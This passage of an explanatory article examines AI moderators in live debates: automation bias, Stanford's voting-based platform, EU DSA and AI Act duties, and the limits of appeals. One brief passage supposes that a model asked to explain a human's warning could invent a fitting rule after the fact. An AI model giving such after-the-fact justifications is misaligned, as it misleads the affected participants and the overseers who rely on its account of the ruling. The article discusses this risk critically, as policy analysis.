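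The accuracy of the AI's first three suggestions did not affect how people handled the next seven. So a chairperson may not become more careful after seeing the model make a few early mistakes.

The way a program presents its advice can matter a great deal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers made the AI wrong about one of each person's two illegal posts:

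| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Typical time when the AI was right | 3.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

The difference was large when the AI was wrong, but could be due to chance when it was right. Mistakes that pointed to a closely related law did the most damage. Moderators often make this kind of mistake, for example by treating a harsh remark about a plan as an insult to a person.

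The participants were ordinary users, and trained moderators might be harder to mislead. In the consumer disputes that Li and colleagues studied, people also deferred more to cited rules when the advice was labelled as AI. A program could show the chairperson one reason to warn Ana and one reason not to. Both would have to be very short, because nobody can stop a live argument for three minutes to study each remark.

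### When the model acts first

A model that acts by itself can warn Ana within seconds, while everyone still remembers what she said. The human then reviews only disputed rulings, so this arrangement takes little of their time.

Appeals can miss errors because people who disagree with a ruling may never dispute it, just as few Habermolt users corrected their AI agents. If Ana is too embarrassed to complain or thinks it's pointless, a wrong warning will stand. In a calm forum, where most warnings may be mistaken, a reviewer who sees only complaints could badly underestimate the error rate. Checking a random sample of rulings as well would give a better estimate.

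The reviewer also sees the model's ruling first, which invites automation bias. The program could instead show only the rule and the transcript until the reviewer has decided.

How much a model should do alone depends partly on whether people can undo its actions. Stanford's platform automates routine tasks, such as ending a turn after 45 seconds, but its developers want a human involved in most AI interventions in live discussions. They are especially cautious about anything that could change a conversation irreversibly. Silencing Ana for five minutes could decide who wins the argument, whereas an unnecessary invitation to Cem takes up only a few seconds.

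### When participants vote

In the platform's original design, participants could vote to silence a speaker. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes software that transcribed the discussion and scored it for toxicity. If a score passed a threshold, the software privately asked the other participants whether the remark was offensive. If most said yes, it cut the speaker off for a few minutes.

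By 2026 the platform had added a human decision at the end, as Gelauff and colleagues describe:

1. The software flags a remark if its toxicity score is too high or it contains a listed word. Participants can also report someone for being abusive or off-topic.
2. The software polls everyone except the person who made the report and the person accused.
3. It sends the result to a human supervisor.
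4. The supervisor can do nothing, message the person, stop them from speaking for a while or block them from the platform.

The vote gives the supervisor information that a transcript lacks, because the people in the room know whether they felt attacked. But people may vote for their own side. Suppose Ben reports Ana, and the software polls Cem, Dina and Eli. Dina supports Ana's plan and Eli opposes it. If both vote with their side, Cem decides alone. In a larger room, a clear majority could vote to silence its critics, so the supervisor shouldn't simply carry out the result.

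Groups also vote on when to change the subject. Anyone can propose moving on, and the software changes the topic if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two in favour. If a group spends 120% of the allotted time on one topic, the software moves the group on anyway. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the platform as "AI-assisted" because the group, rather than the AI, makes the decision at crucial points like these.

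The developers also gave up some equality to make the rules easier to follow. In early tests, participants preferred a visible queue to a hidden system that shared out turns slightly more equally. With a visible queue, Cem can see that he is third and check that nobody jumps ahead.

The platform has done well in comparisons with human moderators. Opinions shifted similarly under both in the Finnish trial, and *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* reports that people learned about the topics and became less polarised whether a human or the software moderated.

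The software's invitations to speak also seem to work. After three minutes of silence, a participant may get a private message on screen. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports that these messages made people 65% more likely to ask to speak within 30 seconds. GPT-4 rated the resulting contributions about as highly as others.

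These results cover the whole platform, in discussions with prepared arguments and no winner. They don't show whether votes on abuse are accurate, or whether the system could handle people as angry as Ana and Ben.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws set minimum standards for some AI moderators. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services that carry or store what their users post. It has applied to services of all sizes, with some exemptions, since February 2024. The AI Act governs AI systems themselves.

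| Duty | Where it comes from | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the moderation rules in clear language, including any use of algorithms and human review | DSA, Article 14 | All intermediary services, including websites that host users' posts |
| Give specific reasons for removing or restricting a post or account, including whether automation played a part | DSA, Article 17 | Hosting services |
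| Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone | DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms, with an exemption for most small companies |
| Make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people |

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, but not this duty.

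The DSA has large gaps in its coverage of debates. It doesn't apply to a meeting in a hall. A private video call probably doesn't count as an online platform, because the DSA defines those as services that spread information to the public. But if Ana and Ben quarrel in the comments on a large social network, all three DSA duties in the table apply to the network.

Whether a statement of reasons is required also depends on the type of intervention. Removing Ana's comment or suspending her account would require one, but a warning that leaves her comment in place probably wouldn't, because it restricts nothing, even if it embarrasses her publicly. Many of the interventions an AI facilitator makes, such as choosing who speaks next or summarising one side badly, are therefore largely outside these rules.

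The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but doesn't set a minimum time for each one. A reviewer who approved every ruling after a glance might satisfy the wording without catching any mistakes. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that experts and human rights bodies consider the way platforms use automation in moderation relevant to human rights.

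The AI Act's disclosure duty covers a moderator that chats with participants, but it may not cover a hidden classifier that only alerts a human chairperson. Article 50 also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter rules for satire. Virginia's governor vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required campaign advertisements to disclose their use of AI, Governing reports, but Reid disclosed his anyway.

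### A useful explanation

A legal duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee that the reasons will help. If Ana were told only "Your comment broke our rules on respectful discussion", she wouldn't know which words were the problem. A better explanation would quote "people like you", state that the rule bans labelling other participants, and add that she may still call Ben's arguments careless. It should also state whether a human checked the ruling and how she can challenge it.

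People may be more willing to have language models explain rulings than make them. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes a study by Katsaros and colleagues in which participants played users whose post had been removed. They thought less of decisions made by language models than of those made by humans. But the researchers concluded that models could build trust by explaining decisions and helping users understand the rules.

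If a human chairperson warns a debater because he is tired of her, a model asked to explain the warning could still find a rule that fits. The person or program that makes a ruling should therefore record the reason at the time, and the model should explain only that reason.

### What an appeal can repair

Most complaint systems suit posts, which a platform can restore days later. In a live debate, a successful appeal may come too late. Suppose an AI moderator wrongly silences Ana for two minutes at 7:40, and a human overturns the ruling at 8:15. By then Ben has answered her unfinished argument, and the group has moved on to another topic, parking.

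The chairperson can still announce the mistake to everyone who saw the ruling and give Ana her two minutes back. Stanford's platform makes a similar correction automatically by pausing a speaker's clock when someone interrupts. If the meeting ends with a vote, the chairperson can also postpone it until any appeals are settled. That protects the decision, but it can't recreate the reply Ana would have made at 7:40, erase the impression that she had misbehaved, or bring back someone who left because of how the moderator treated her.

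Bhatia and Sukthankar considered a similar problem on Polis, where users vote on each other's comments. If a moderator accepts a bad comment, other users can still vote it down, but if a moderator rejects a good one, they will probably never see it. This is a reason for a debate moderator to start with interventions that do little harm if they are wrong, such as a reminder to the whole group. Leniency can also do harm, because winning an appeal afterwards can't undo an evening of insults.

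A quick appeal during the debate would help more than a thorough one the next day. Each person could have one challenge, and the chairperson could have 30 seconds to compare the remark with the rule. If the answer still wasn't clear, the warning would lapse. The organisers could examine the disputed rulings later and change the rule if the same problem kept coming up.

Cem's problem is harder to appeal because the moderator just didn't call on him, so there is no ruling to contest. A log that includes decisions to stay silent, like the one in Liu and colleagues' system, would give him evidence for a complaint, but only if the log is accurate. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault on Stanford's platform kept its invitations to speak from appearing on participants' screens, but the software recorded them as shown. An organiser who checked those records would have told someone like Cem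 that the moderator had invited him to speak.
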